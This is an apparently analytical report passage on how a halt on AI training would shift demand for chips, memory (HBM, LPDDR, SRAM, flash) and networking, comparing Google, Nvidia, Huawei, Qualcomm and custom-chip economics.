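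Faster memory does not always help as much as its specifications suggest. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user at a time, as in a robot or a car. A cheap L4 GPU reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, but an H100 reached only 27%. The H100's rated bandwidth is eleven times the L4's, but it delivered less than four times as much. With large batches, Recasens and colleagues found that attention used over 90% of the available bandwidth. Expensive memory is therefore easiest to justify in large shared services.

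### What each workload needs

The table compares the main workloads for a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters. Activations are the intermediate results that a chip keeps during training to work out how to correct each parameter.

| Workload | Usual limit | Memory | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Computation | 1,120 GB plus activations | High bandwidth across thousands of chips |
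| Prefill | Computation | 140 GB plus caches for the prompts | Modest |
| Decode | Memory bandwidth and capacity | 140 GB plus about 10 GB per user with 32,000 tokens | Fast, with little delay, within a group of chips |
| Full fine-tuning | Computation | 1,120 GB plus activations | High bandwidth within a small cluster |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | Computation | About 150 GB plus activations | Modest |
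| Reinforcement learning, generating | Memory bandwidth and capacity | Same as decode, for each copy | Little between copies |
| Reinforcement learning, updating | Computation | Same as full fine-tuning | Same as full fine-tuning |

Pre-training is limited by computation because the developer already has all the text and can process it in very large batches. *All About Rooflines* gives the example of 512 passages of 4,096 tokens each, divided among 128 GPUs. Each GPU gets about 16,000 tokens, more than 50 times the H100's break-even batch. The chips also need a fast network because they must combine their corrections to the parameters at every step. DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs to train DeepSeek-V3, and larger runs use many more.

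Prefill resembles training because the chip can process a whole prompt at once. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens, it reads the weights once and uses them for all 4,000 tokens. For one Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) finds that decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. It also finds that prefill is moving towards memory limits in models that use a smaller share of their parameters per token.

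Prefill also needs little networking if the operator divides the model by layers, so that each chip passes its results only to the next. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) estimated the networking needs of DeepSeek-V3 in *Another Giant Leap*, using a prefill chip that Nvidia had just announced. They found that an ordinary PCIe connection, the standard link between components in a computer, could carry about 68 times as many tokens as the chip could process.

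Operators often run prefill and decode on separate servers. DeepSeek does this in its own service, according to Zhao and colleagues. An operator could therefore buy different chips for the two phases.

Decode on a large model needs fast links between chips because the weights do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up 670 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold, and each user with a 32,000-token conversation adds another gigabyte, according to *BOOST* (2026). When the experts sit on different chips, every token has to travel to its experts and back in each layer.

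Zhao and colleagues estimated how much the links between chips limit DeepSeek-V3's speed. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, that each token goes to nine experts, and that the model has 61 layers. With InfiniBand links between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second, a user could get at most 67 tokens per second. With the 900-gigabyte-per-second links inside one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the limit rises to about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical and leave out most of the delays in a real system.

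Those delays matter once the links are fast. At 900 gigabytes per second, each exchange in this example takes less than 7 microseconds, so a fixed delay of even a few microseconds would noticeably slow it. Ma and Patterson argue that low delay matters more than bandwidth in decode, because the chips exchange small messages very often. Networks built for training mostly prioritise bandwidth.

Large batches still strain bandwidth. Elango and colleagues calculate that, with such batches, moving tokens between GPUs takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. They count only one of the three weight matrices in each expert, so the true ratio is probably closer to three, but the network would still be the bottleneck.

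A training-only halt would probably hurt sales of the networks that connect thousands of chips across a building more than sales of the links within a rack. Those links are a substantial business. Patel and colleagues put the cost of Nvidia's version, including switches, at about $8,000 per GPU, just over a tenth of a cluster's total cost.

### Fine-tuning and small training runs

Full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, needs far more memory than loading the model to run it. In a common method, the chips store 16 bytes for each parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its latest correction, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that steer later corrections. For 70 billion parameters, that is 1,120 gigabytes, enough to fill 14 H100s before counting activations. The parameters alone take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s.

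User caches can close the memory gap between serving a model and training it. Qwen-2.5 72B's cache takes up 327 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 32,000 tokens needs about 10.5 gigabytes. With 93 users holding such conversations at once, serving the model would need as much memory as fully fine-tuning it. A halt that moved chips from training to serving would therefore not necessarily reduce the memory each chip needs.

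Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones alongside them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns (16.8 million parameters), a developer might train two thin matrices with 131,000 parameters in total. If the new parameters amount to 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning needs about 151 gigabytes of memory plus activations. A small server can hold that, and compressing the frozen weights would leave room for more. The amount of arithmetic falls by only about a third, because the chip still has to run every example through the whole model and trace the errors back through it.

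Both kinds of fine-tuning process many tokens at once, so computation is usually the limit, as in pre-training. Most jobs would fall well below the MIRI draft's ceilings. Fully fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 operations by the six-operations rule. The draft requires no oversight below 10^22 operations, which would be enough to fine-tune the same model on about 24 billion tokens.

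New training below the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations would need the same kind of chip as frontier training, but in much smaller clusters. A thousand H100s would complete the largest legal run in twelve days at peak speed, or about a month at 35% of peak, a more realistic rate for training. These smaller runs would sustain some demand for compute-heavy chips, but few buyers would need a network for 100,000 of them.

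### Reinforcement learning is partly inference

In reinforcement learning, the chips usually spend most of their time generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is ordinary decode.

| Measurement | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|
| Base workload | 49% |
| Same setup, longer reasoning | 58% |
| Another model scores the answers | 71% |
| Code, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| Mathematics, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
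| Answers up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

The first two figures come from the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the third from *RollPacker* (2025) and the last three from *History Rhymes* (2025). The teams used different models and hardware, so the table shows a range rather than a trend. However, longer answers did raise the share within the survey's tests and within those in *History Rhymes*.

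Generation takes up a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for only about a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every token. Chips spend most of the extra time reading memory, but some sit idle. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish its share of the attempts sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase, waiting for the longest answers.

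If a halt limits training by the number of operations, a reinforcement learning run that reaches the limit will usually have occupied its chips for longer than a pre-training run of the same size. Banning the reinforcement learning run therefore frees more hardware than its operation count suggests.

Labs can also use different machines for the two phases. *ReFlow* (2026) describes a growing number of systems that generate attempts on one group of chips while another group updates the model. The copies that generate the attempts work independently, as *RLBoost* (2025) points out, so they do not need the fast network that joins the training chips. Hardware built to run models for customers would suit them well.

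A broad halt would therefore remove some demand for inference-type chips as well as the demand for training chips. Suppose a lab has 100 chips, with 50 serving customers, 20 doing reinforcement learning and 30 doing other training. If generation takes 70% of the reinforcement learning time, it occupies 14 chips, so 64 of the lab's chips are running models. A halt on all training would idle 36 chips doing training-type work and 14 doing inference-type work, which is 22% of the inference total. The remaining chips would do only inference, but the lab would need fewer inference-type chips than before until its customers' use grew enough to make up the difference.

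## Would inference chips carry less high-bandwidth memory?

Most inference chips would probably carry at least as much HBM as training chips. When Google designed one of each in 2026, it gave the inference chip 66% more HBM per unit of computing power. The main exception is chips built for prefill, which runs well on cheaper memory. Under a training-only halt, the average chip could therefore carry more HBM or less, depending on whether operators bought separate hardware for prefill. Total HBM orders would very likely fall in the first year of a broad halt even if the average chip carried more, because buyers would order fewer chips.

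There are good reasons to expect inference chips to need less high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Ma and Patterson point out that inference chips used to be cut-down training chips, often with less memory. HBM has also become more expensive relative to ordinary memory. Its price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of DDR4, a conventional server memory, fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Unexpected demand pushed up all memory prices in 2026, but Ma and Patterson think the two prices will keep diverging in the long term. A company that only ran models could save a good deal of money by avoiding HBM.

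### Google's matched pair

Google announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference in April 2026. *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that TSMC makes both on its 3-nanometre processes and that both use the same generation of HBM. Their differences therefore come mostly from the work Google expects each to do. The first four rows below are specifications from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), and the last two are memory divided by speed. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.

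| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops | −20% |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB | +33% |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s | +32% |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB | +200% |
| HBM per petaflop | 17.1 GB | 28.5 GB | +66% |
| HBM bandwidth per petaflop | 0.52 TB/s | 0.85 TB/s | +64% |

Google's 8t training chip has six HBM stacks and its 8i inference chip has eight, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That works out to 36 gigabytes per stack on both chips, so Google used much the same memory and put more of it on the inference chip. At Hot Chips, Google's presenters showed the two chips unlabeled and asked which was which. Most of the audience correctly guessed that the one with more memory was for inference.

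The 8i has less computing power than the 8t because decode would leave much of the 8t's idle. To keep its arithmetic units fully busy, the 8t has to perform about 1,930 four-bit operations for every byte it fetches from HBM, and the 8i about 1,170. Decode rarely comes close to either figure, so memory would still usually limit the 8i's speed, though the 8i would waste less of its computing power than the 8t.

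Google also tripled the SRAM from its previous chip, to 384 megabytes. Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized it for the KV caches of reasoning models. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, it would hold a cache of about 5,500 tokens. If a full pod of 1,024 working chips used all its SRAM for caches, it would hold 5.6 million tokens, or 56 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. That takes some load off the HBM, but a busy service has far more than 56 users per thousand chips, and Google added HBM as well.

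This is one company's judgement, and customers have not yet tested it with large orders. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both chips as "coming soon" in November. The chips' uses also overlap, since Google recommends the 8i for post-training as well as inference, and both can run either kind of work.

Vahdat (2026) announced two more systems in November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, which doubles both computing power and HBM bandwidth and leaves their ratio unchanged. The 8tx uses the training chip's silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, but Google markets it for running models on sensitive data and for small-scale training. Google evidently thinks the training chip, which has less HBM, is good enough for some customers who only want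 to run models. If a halt left Google with unsold training chips, it would already have a way to sell them for inference.

Comparisons between companies are much less clear. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, a newer and faster generation, and a rated 4-bit training speed of 35 petaflops, which gives 8.2 gigabytes per petaflop. AMD's MI455X has 10.8. Both ratios are well below that of Google's training chip, although Nvidia and AMD sell these GPUs for inference too. The gap between Google and its competitors is larger than the gap between Google's own two chips. A halt would not change the amount of HBM in each chip for buyers who use Rubin for everything.

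### Nvidia's chips without HBM

Nvidia has designed two inference chips with no HBM, one for each phase. It announced the first, Rubin CPX, in September 2025. Patel and colleagues used this prefill chip for their networking estimates. Rubin CPX had 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, and up to 30 petaflops of 4-bit computing power. GDDR7 is slower than HBM but uses much less power, and its lower speed matters little in prefill, where computation is usually the limit.

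Nvidia had removed Rubin CPX from its roadmap by March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). It has not formally cancelled the chip. Company representatives told journalists who asked that Nvidia was focusing on the Groq 3 LPU instead, according to ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA*. Some customers may still install CPX chips because they have already adapted their software for them.

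The Groq chip speeds up decode, so it does not replace CPX, which was meant for prefill. Rubin GPUs handle prefill in Nvidia's current designs. Dropping CPX therefore moved that work back onto chips with HBM, which shows that work that can run without HBM does not always move to chips without it. Nvidia has not explained the decision in detail. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) expressed doubt that CPX offered much beyond the Rubin GPU, except perhaps faster attention. Flexibility may also have been a factor, because an operator can switch a Rubin GPU between prefill and decode as demand changes, whereas a CPX would be poor at decode.

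The Groq 3 LPU has no HBM and stores a model's weights in SRAM. Samsung makes the chip, which comes from Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed for $20 billion. Nvidia lists 500 megabytes of SRAM per chip, with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. The chip has almost seven times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU but less than a five-hundredth of the memory capacity.

Nvidia joins 256 of these chips in a rack called LPX, which has 128 gigabytes of SRAM. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it would fill four racks, or 1,024 chips, with almost no room left for caches. Two Rubin GPUs could hold the same weights in their HBM, with 76 gigabytes to spare. The present LPU's smallest number format is 8 bits, however, so the model would need eight racks. ServeTheHome reports that a version with 4-bit support is due in 2027.

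Ma and Patterson write that Groq and Cerebras tried about a decade ago to avoid DRAM by filling very large chips with SRAM. Language models soon became too large for the chips, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

The LPX rack also has 12 terabytes of external DDR5 memory, according to NVIDIA, more than 90 times its SRAM. *Nvidia Inference*, from an engineer's blog (jianyuh, 2026), describes one use for it, in which reprogrammable chips in the rack each connect the LPUs to as much as 256 gigabytes of DDR5 that holds the KV caches of small helper models. If the memory consists of standard 64-gigabyte modules like those in Ma and Patterson's comparison, the whole rack's DDR5 delivers less than 10 terabytes per second, under half the bandwidth of a single Rubin GPU. It is useful for storage but too slow to replace HBM in serving a large model quickly.

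Nvidia therefore sells the LPX as an optional addition to a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and describes three ways of dividing the work between them.

| Arrangement | Rubin GPUs, with HBM | LPUs, with SRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prefill and decode | Prefill | All of decode, including the KV cache |
| Split within each layer | Attention and the KV cache | The feed-forward part, which holds most of the weights |
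| Drafting | The large model, which checks the drafts | A small model that guesses the next tokens |

The first arrangement uses the least HBM but needs a model small enough for SRAM. Nvidia's best public result is with Gemma 4 31B, which at 8 bits fills a quarter of one rack's SRAM. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second with prompts of 100,000 tokens. Nvidia says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative. But StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that Nvidia ran its test on a private system before release, while the competing figures came from live public services.

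For models with a trillion parameters, Nvidia projects that adding LPX racks could raise throughput per megawatt as much as 35-fold. If the gain in practice were close to that, an operator selling very fast replies would need far fewer GPUs, and so far less HBM, per token. But such replies are a premium product. In its projection, Nvidia prices the two fastest tiers at $45 and $150 per million tokens, compared with $3 and $6 for the middle tiers. The chip has been in full production since August 2026, and Nvidia names Nebius as the first cloud company to adopt it.

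A halt would make SRAM designs somewhat safer to buy. The early Groq and Cerebras chips failed to keep up because models grew. Under a halt, a rack that fits today's largest model would still fit the largest model years later. KV caches could keep growing, though, as people gave agents longer tasks.

### Cheaper DRAM from Qualcomm, Intel and Huawei

Other companies have replaced HBM with LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. Ma and Patterson roughly estimate that LPDDR5 holds five times as much data per watt as HBM4 but delivers less than half the bandwidth per watt.

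Qualcomm (2025) announced the AI200 for data centres in October 2025 and chose LPDDR memory for its capacity and lower cost. Each card has 768 gigabytes, more than two and a half times the memory of a Rubin GPU, and a full rack has 43 terabytes. Qualcomm now lists the product as active. Its first big customer is Humain, a Saudi AI company that aims to install 200 megawatts of Qualcomm racks starting in 2026, according to Qualcomm.

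At 140 kilowatts per rack, 200 megawatts would power about 1,400 AI200 racks if all of it went to the racks. Together, they would have as much LPDDR as about 210,000 Rubin GPUs have HBM. That is a large order for a new product but small compared with the 5.9 million AI chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

Qualcomm's next card, the AI250, addresses LPDDR's low bandwidth by doing some of the calculation close to the memory. Qualcomm gives it an "effective" bandwidth of 133 terabytes per second, 18 times that of the AI200, which implies about 7.4 terabytes per second for the AI200. Ordinary LPDDR5 modules totaling 768 gigabytes would deliver only about 2.5, by Ma and Patterson's figures. Qualcomm may use faster LPDDR, but its "effective" bandwidth probably also includes something that HBM specifications leave out, so the numbers are hard to compare.

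Intel's version, Crescent Island, is further from release. Customers were due to receive samples in the second half of 2026, with a full launch in 2027, according to TweakTown's *Intel 'Crescent Island' GPUs set to have up to 480 GB LPDDR5X* (2026). Intel (2026) describes it as an air-cooled 350-watt card with up to 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, though the reference card has only 160. The card would fit into older data centres that lack liquid cooling.

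Huawei's Ascend 950 is the best test of cheap memory, because Huawei sells the same processor with two kinds of it.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Prefill | Decode and training |
| Memory | 128 GB, probably similar to LPDDR | 144 GB of HBM |
| Bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Production | Since early 2026 | Due in late 2026 |

The two chips have almost the same memory capacity, but the 950DT has two and a half times the bandwidth. Huawei makes one chip for prefill and another for everything else, whereas Google makes one for training and another for inference. A halt would affect the two companies' lineups in opposite ways.

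Suppose buyers order 100 chips: 40 for training, 30 for decode and 30 for prefill. If they buy Huawei's chips, 70 have HBM. A halt that removed the 40 training chips would leave 30 with HBM and 30 without, cutting the share with HBM from 70% to 50%. If they buy Google's chips, they order 40 of the 8t and 60 of the 8i, an average of 259 gigabytes of HBM per chip. After the halt, all 60 remaining chips would be 8i, and the average would rise to 288 gigabytes.

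Huawei's design partly reflects American export controls, which limit its supply of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the company used cheaper memory for prefill to save its scarce HBM for work that needed the bandwidth. The production figures fit that explanation. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, half are 950PRs and only about 320,000 are 950DTs. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs, which use stockpiled or smuggled HBM and have the same memory capacity as the 950PR but twice the bandwidth.

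Buyers outside China do not face that restriction. The Ascend 950PR is good evidence that a company can build and sell large numbers of prefill chips without HBM, but weaker evidence that a company with plenty of HBM would want to. Nvidia's treatment of Rubin CPX suggests it would not.

### High-bandwidth flash

A newer idea is to keep some HBM and add a larger, slower layer of high-bandwidth flash behind it. High-bandwidth flash stacks flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, much as HBM stacks DRAM. SanDisk proposed the technology, and SK Hynix later joined in developing it. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix bets on high-bandwidth flash to tackle AI memory bottlenecks*, reports that AI agents are generating more data than companies can afford to keep in HBM and DRAM.

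Ma and Patterson estimate that a flash stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for an HBM4 stack, at the same reading speed. Flash has two serious drawbacks. Each read takes microseconds to begin, far longer than with DRAM, and repeated writing wears the memory out. Weights never change during inference, so they could be stored in flash. The KV cache changes with every token, and Ma and Patterson conclude that flash could not hold it and that a system would still need DRAM as well.

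Yu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving*, are more optimistic about caches. They simulated 16 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs running GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model, first on recorded conversations with AI agents and then on conversations five times as long. In some versions they added flash to the usual eight stacks of HBM, and in others they replaced HBM stacks with flash.

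| Stacks per GPU | Hours to finish, recorded conversations | Hours to finish, longer conversations | Average time per token, recorded conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 HBM | 2.2 | 42.1 | 161 ms |
| 8 HBM and 8 flash, fastest version | 1.0 | 5.5 | 182 ms |
| 6 HBM and 2 flash | 1.1 | 8.9 | 234 ms |
| 4 HBM and 4 flash | 1.2 | 7.6 | 258 ms |
| 2 HBM and 6 flash | 1.4 | 8.0 | 279 ms |

The system finished the recorded conversations in 38% less time, even with three quarters of its HBM removed. The extra capacity let it keep old caches on the GPU, so it rarely had to reload or recompute them when an agent sent its next request. But each token took 73% longer to reach the individual user.

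The result does not hold for every model. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller model that uses all its parameters for every token, Yu and colleagues found that replacing half the HBM with flash made the job 6% slower and increased its energy use by 22%. Adding flash without removing any HBM made the job 21% faster. Flash would therefore reduce HBM orders only if chip designers replaced HBM with it, and adding flash alongside HBM brings larger gains.

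How quickly the flash wears out depends heavily on the software. In one set-up, Yu and colleagues estimated that the flash would last about a year if the system took requests in order of arrival, and more than 13 years if it gave priority to requests whose caches were already on the GPU and kept a tenth of the memory in reserve. Both estimates assume that each cell survives 100,000 rewrites. They also had to use write speeds from ordinary solid-state drives, because few specifications exist. Their simulator came within 4% of real GPUs in tests without flash, but they had no flash-equipped GPU to compare it with. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, also found large gains in throughput, but only if flash could sustain read speeds like HBM's and its endurance improved significantly.

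### Which work can manage without HBM

A simple way to compare these memories is to divide capacity by bandwidth, which gives the time a chip needs to read its entire memory once. Adding units of the same memory increases both in proportion, so the time stays the same. The LPU figures below come from NVIDIA and the rest from Ma and Patterson.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once |
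|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM, one Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 0.003 ms |
| HBM4, one stack | 48 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 29 ms |
| High-bandwidth flash, one stack | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 313 ms |
| LPDDR5, one module | 16 GB | 0.05 TB/s | 314 ms |
| DDR5, one module | 64 GB | 0.05 TB/s | 1,255 ms |

In decode, a chip that needs all of its stored data for every token can produce at most one token per user in the time it takes to read that data. With the memory full, the limit is 34 tokens per second for HBM4 and about three for LPDDR5 and flash. An operator can raise HBM4's limit by leaving some of the memory empty. NVIDIA puts the most popular agent tools at about 60 tokens per second, so a service that filled its LPDDR with weights and active caches would be far too slow for them.

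LPDDR and flash work much better when each token needs only a small part of the stored data. This is the case for mixture-of-experts models with few users and for old conversations waiting for the user's next message. Customers who run large jobs overnight may also accept slow output for a lower price. Prefill can use slower memory too. Small models can run from SRAM when customers want very high speed.

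People who expect HBM's share to shrink can point to several developments. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes Nvidia's purchase of Groq's technology as a sign of a fundamental shift in how inference uses memory. Agents also read far more text than they write, which increases prefill and the number of stored caches. If operators built separate systems for each kind of work, HBM might be used only in the systems that handle active conversations.

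However, most of the money probably goes to that part. A large chatbot or coding service has many simultaneous users who hold long conversations and expect quick replies, so it needs both memory capacity and bandwidth. So far only HBM offers enough of each. Google's 8i is a chip for this market. The LPX depends on HBM in the GPUs beside it, and in the flash simulations the fastest systems kept all eight HBM stacks.

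The table below projects HBM orders in the first year of a broad halt, compared with no halt. It assumes that inference keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, in which case a halt would cut orders for computing power by 42%. It also assumes that buyers who use Google's pair would have split new computing power equally between the two chips without a halt. The 30% share for prefill is a guess.

| What buyers do under the halt | HBM per unit of computing power | Total HBM ordered |
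|---|---|---|
| Use one kind of GPU for everything, as before | No change | −42% |
| Stop buying chips like the 8t and buy only chips like the 8i | +25% | −27% |
| Use one kind of GPU, but move 30% of orders to prefill chips without HBM | −30% | −59% |
| Buy only chips like the 8i, but move 30% of orders to prefill chips without HBM | −13% | −49% |

In the first year, most buyers' situation would probably resemble the first row, since Nvidia's GPUs dominate the market and the same GPU does both training and inference. The changes in the last two rows would take longer because hardware development is slow. Vahdat says Google anticipated the demand for inference several years before it announced the 8i. Outside China, the best-known prefill chip without HBM is Nvidia's, and Nvidia dropped it from its roadmap.

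Lower prices would also discourage a quick move away from HBM. Companies design chips without it largely because it is scarce and expensive, and a 42% fall in orders would make it less so. A buyer considering an LPDDR card might then find that an ordinary GPU cost little more. The switch to cheaper memory would be more likely if inference grew fast enough to keep HBM scarce, but then the HBM makers would have lost fewer orders.

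## Would custom chips replace GPUs?

A training-only halt would probably raise custom chips' share of new orders, but GPUs would still sell in large numbers. Companies that already have a working custom design would benefit because it would stay useful for longer, while those that had yet to pay for one would have fewer chips to spread the cost over. The same factories make most custom chips and GPUs, so a switch to custom chips would cost Nvidia far more than it would cost TSMC or the memory makers.

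### When a custom chip pays for itself

A company that wants its own chip has to pay for engineers, design software and photomasks (the patterned plates that print a chip's layers) before it can make any. After that, each chip costs much less than a GPU, partly because Nvidia's price includes a large profit margin. The number of chips the company needs to break even is the design cost divided by the saving per chip:

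N = F ÷ (P/k − c)

Here F is the design cost, P is the price of a GPU, k is the number of custom chips that do the work of one GPU, and c is the cost of one custom chip.

MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) prices Google's TPUs at $10,500 to $15,000 and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at $40,000 to $50,000. These figures are rough, and they measure different things. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a GPU's price is what customers pay Nvidia, while a TPU's price is what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. That is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to build or buy, as long as it includes its own design work in F. The table uses the midpoint of each price range and an illustrative design cost of $500 million.

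| Custom chips needed per GPU | Saving per custom chip | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,250 | 15,500 |
| 2 | $9,750 | 51,300 |
| 3 | $2,250 | 222,200 |
| 4 | −$1,500 | Never |

The number of custom chips needed to replace one GPU depends on the work. According to specifications in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin has 3.5 times the peak 4-bit speed of Google's TPU 8i but only 2.6 times the memory bandwidth. At the prices above, a custom chip with those ratios would save about $4,600 on decode, where bandwidth matters most, but almost nothing on prefill or training. A halt on training would therefore remove some of the work where such a chip saves least.

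For a very large buyer, the design cost hardly matters. Broadcom ships 51,300 TPUs, the break-even volume, in less than a week. A company that needed 5,000 chips a year would take about ten years to break even, and its chip would be obsolete long before then. The buyer's workload also has to stay much the same. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey, warns that parts of a custom chip can sit idle when new models have features its designers did not plan for.

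### How far the shift has gone without a halt

Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales kept growing at that rate after 2025, they would total roughly 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and TPUs would make up a little over a fifth.

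Amazon is also well advanced. Its in-house chips bring in more than $25 billion a year, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速*, 2026), though that probably includes general-purpose processors and networking chips as well as Trainium, its AI line. In December 2026 Amazon announced Trainium3SR, a system for fast inference. Schilling (2026), in *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, describes the system's chip as SRAM-based. Amazon's next main chip, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027. It should have ten times Trainium3's computing power but only five times its memory bandwidth, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). Its bandwidth per unit of computing power would therefore be half of Trainium3's, whereas Google raised this ratio for its inference chip.

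OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference only. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, find that it produces about as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's Rubin GPU. In the tests, only Rubin used a small model to draft tokens for the large one to check, so Jalapeño could pull ahead if it did the same. However, OpenAI supplied the figures, and the tests used a single question and answer, whereas real agents work through many steps. OpenAI (2026) planned the first installations for the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the production in late 2027.

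Meta and Microsoft are further behind. Shan and colleagues write that neither company's AI chip programme has had a successful start, although both began long before OpenAI's. When they wrote, Meta had placed a large order for its MTIA chips but had received none. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records an initial gigawatt for Meta, with deliveries from the second half of 2027, and plans for three gigawatts by the end of 2028. Microsoft may use OpenAI's design instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft will probably buy 40% of the chips.

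The big cloud companies still buy GPUs. According to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, and Google offers its cloud customers Rubin systems alongside its TPUs. Cloud companies serve thousands of customers with different models and software, and many of those customers want Nvidia hardware. A custom chip suits a company's own large services much better than this varied business.

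### A longer life but fewer orders

A company recovers the cost of designing a custom chip only if it buys enough of the chips before a better design replaces them. A halt on training would give the company more time but would probably reduce how many chips it needed each year.

Suppose a company would have used a chip design for two years if there were no halt. The table projects how long the company would take to buy the same amount of computing power under a halt, using the earlier model of orders and assuming that the design's share of world orders stays constant.

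| Case | Annual growth of surviving uses | Time to buy the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 2.5× | 2.0 years |
| Narrow halt | 2.5× | 2.0 years |
| Broad halt | 2.5× | 2.3 years |
| Narrow halt | 1.5× | 4.6 years |
| Broad halt | 1.5× | 5.2 years |

If inference kept growing quickly, the design would have to last only about four months longer under a broad halt, which frozen models would probably allow. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, the design would have to last more than five years, and competing hardware might make it obsolete even if the models never changed. Trainium4's planned tenfold gain over Trainium3 shows how quickly a chip can become obsolete.

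People would also keep changing how they used frozen models. OpenAI chose one kind of chip for both prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the output) because the balance between the two had shifted so much, first with reasoning models and then with agents. A company that bought prefill and decode chips in a fixed proportion could still end up with the wrong mix under a halt.

The drop in orders would matter most to companies that had not yet designed a chip. Google has already paid for its TPU designs and OpenAI for Jalapeño, so each should keep buying its own chip as long as it costs less than the equivalent GPUs, however few it needs. A newcomer would still have to pay for its design. If it had planned to spread a $500 million design cost over 100,000 chips, the design would add $5,000 to the cost of each. If its order shrank by 42%, the fall in first-year orders projected for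 a broad halt, the design would add about $8,600 per chip.

Nvidia could also cut its prices. A 25% cut would reduce the saving per chip in the two-chips-per-GPU case from $9,750 to $4,125 and raise the break-even number from 51,300 chips to 121,200. For the first few months of a broad halt, buyers would have idle GPUs they had already paid for, and no new chip could compete with those on price.

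Cheaper design work would help newcomers. OpenAI took nine months to get from an initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, or about 16 months counting from the first hiring, according to Shan and colleagues. The usual time is 18 months to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. OpenAI used its own models to speed up the work, and chip designers could keep using such models under a training-only halt. Broadcom also reuses parts of its designs for several customers, which spreads some of the fixed cost.

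Makers of custom chips would probably sell less in the first year of a broad halt than without one. If custom chips provided a quarter of new computing power before the halt, their share would have to reach 43% to offset a 42% fall in total orders. Google and Amazon could move some of their own services to custom chips quickly, but Meta's and OpenAI's chips will not arrive in large numbers until late 2027, and a company starting from nothing would need even longer.

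### Chips with one model built in

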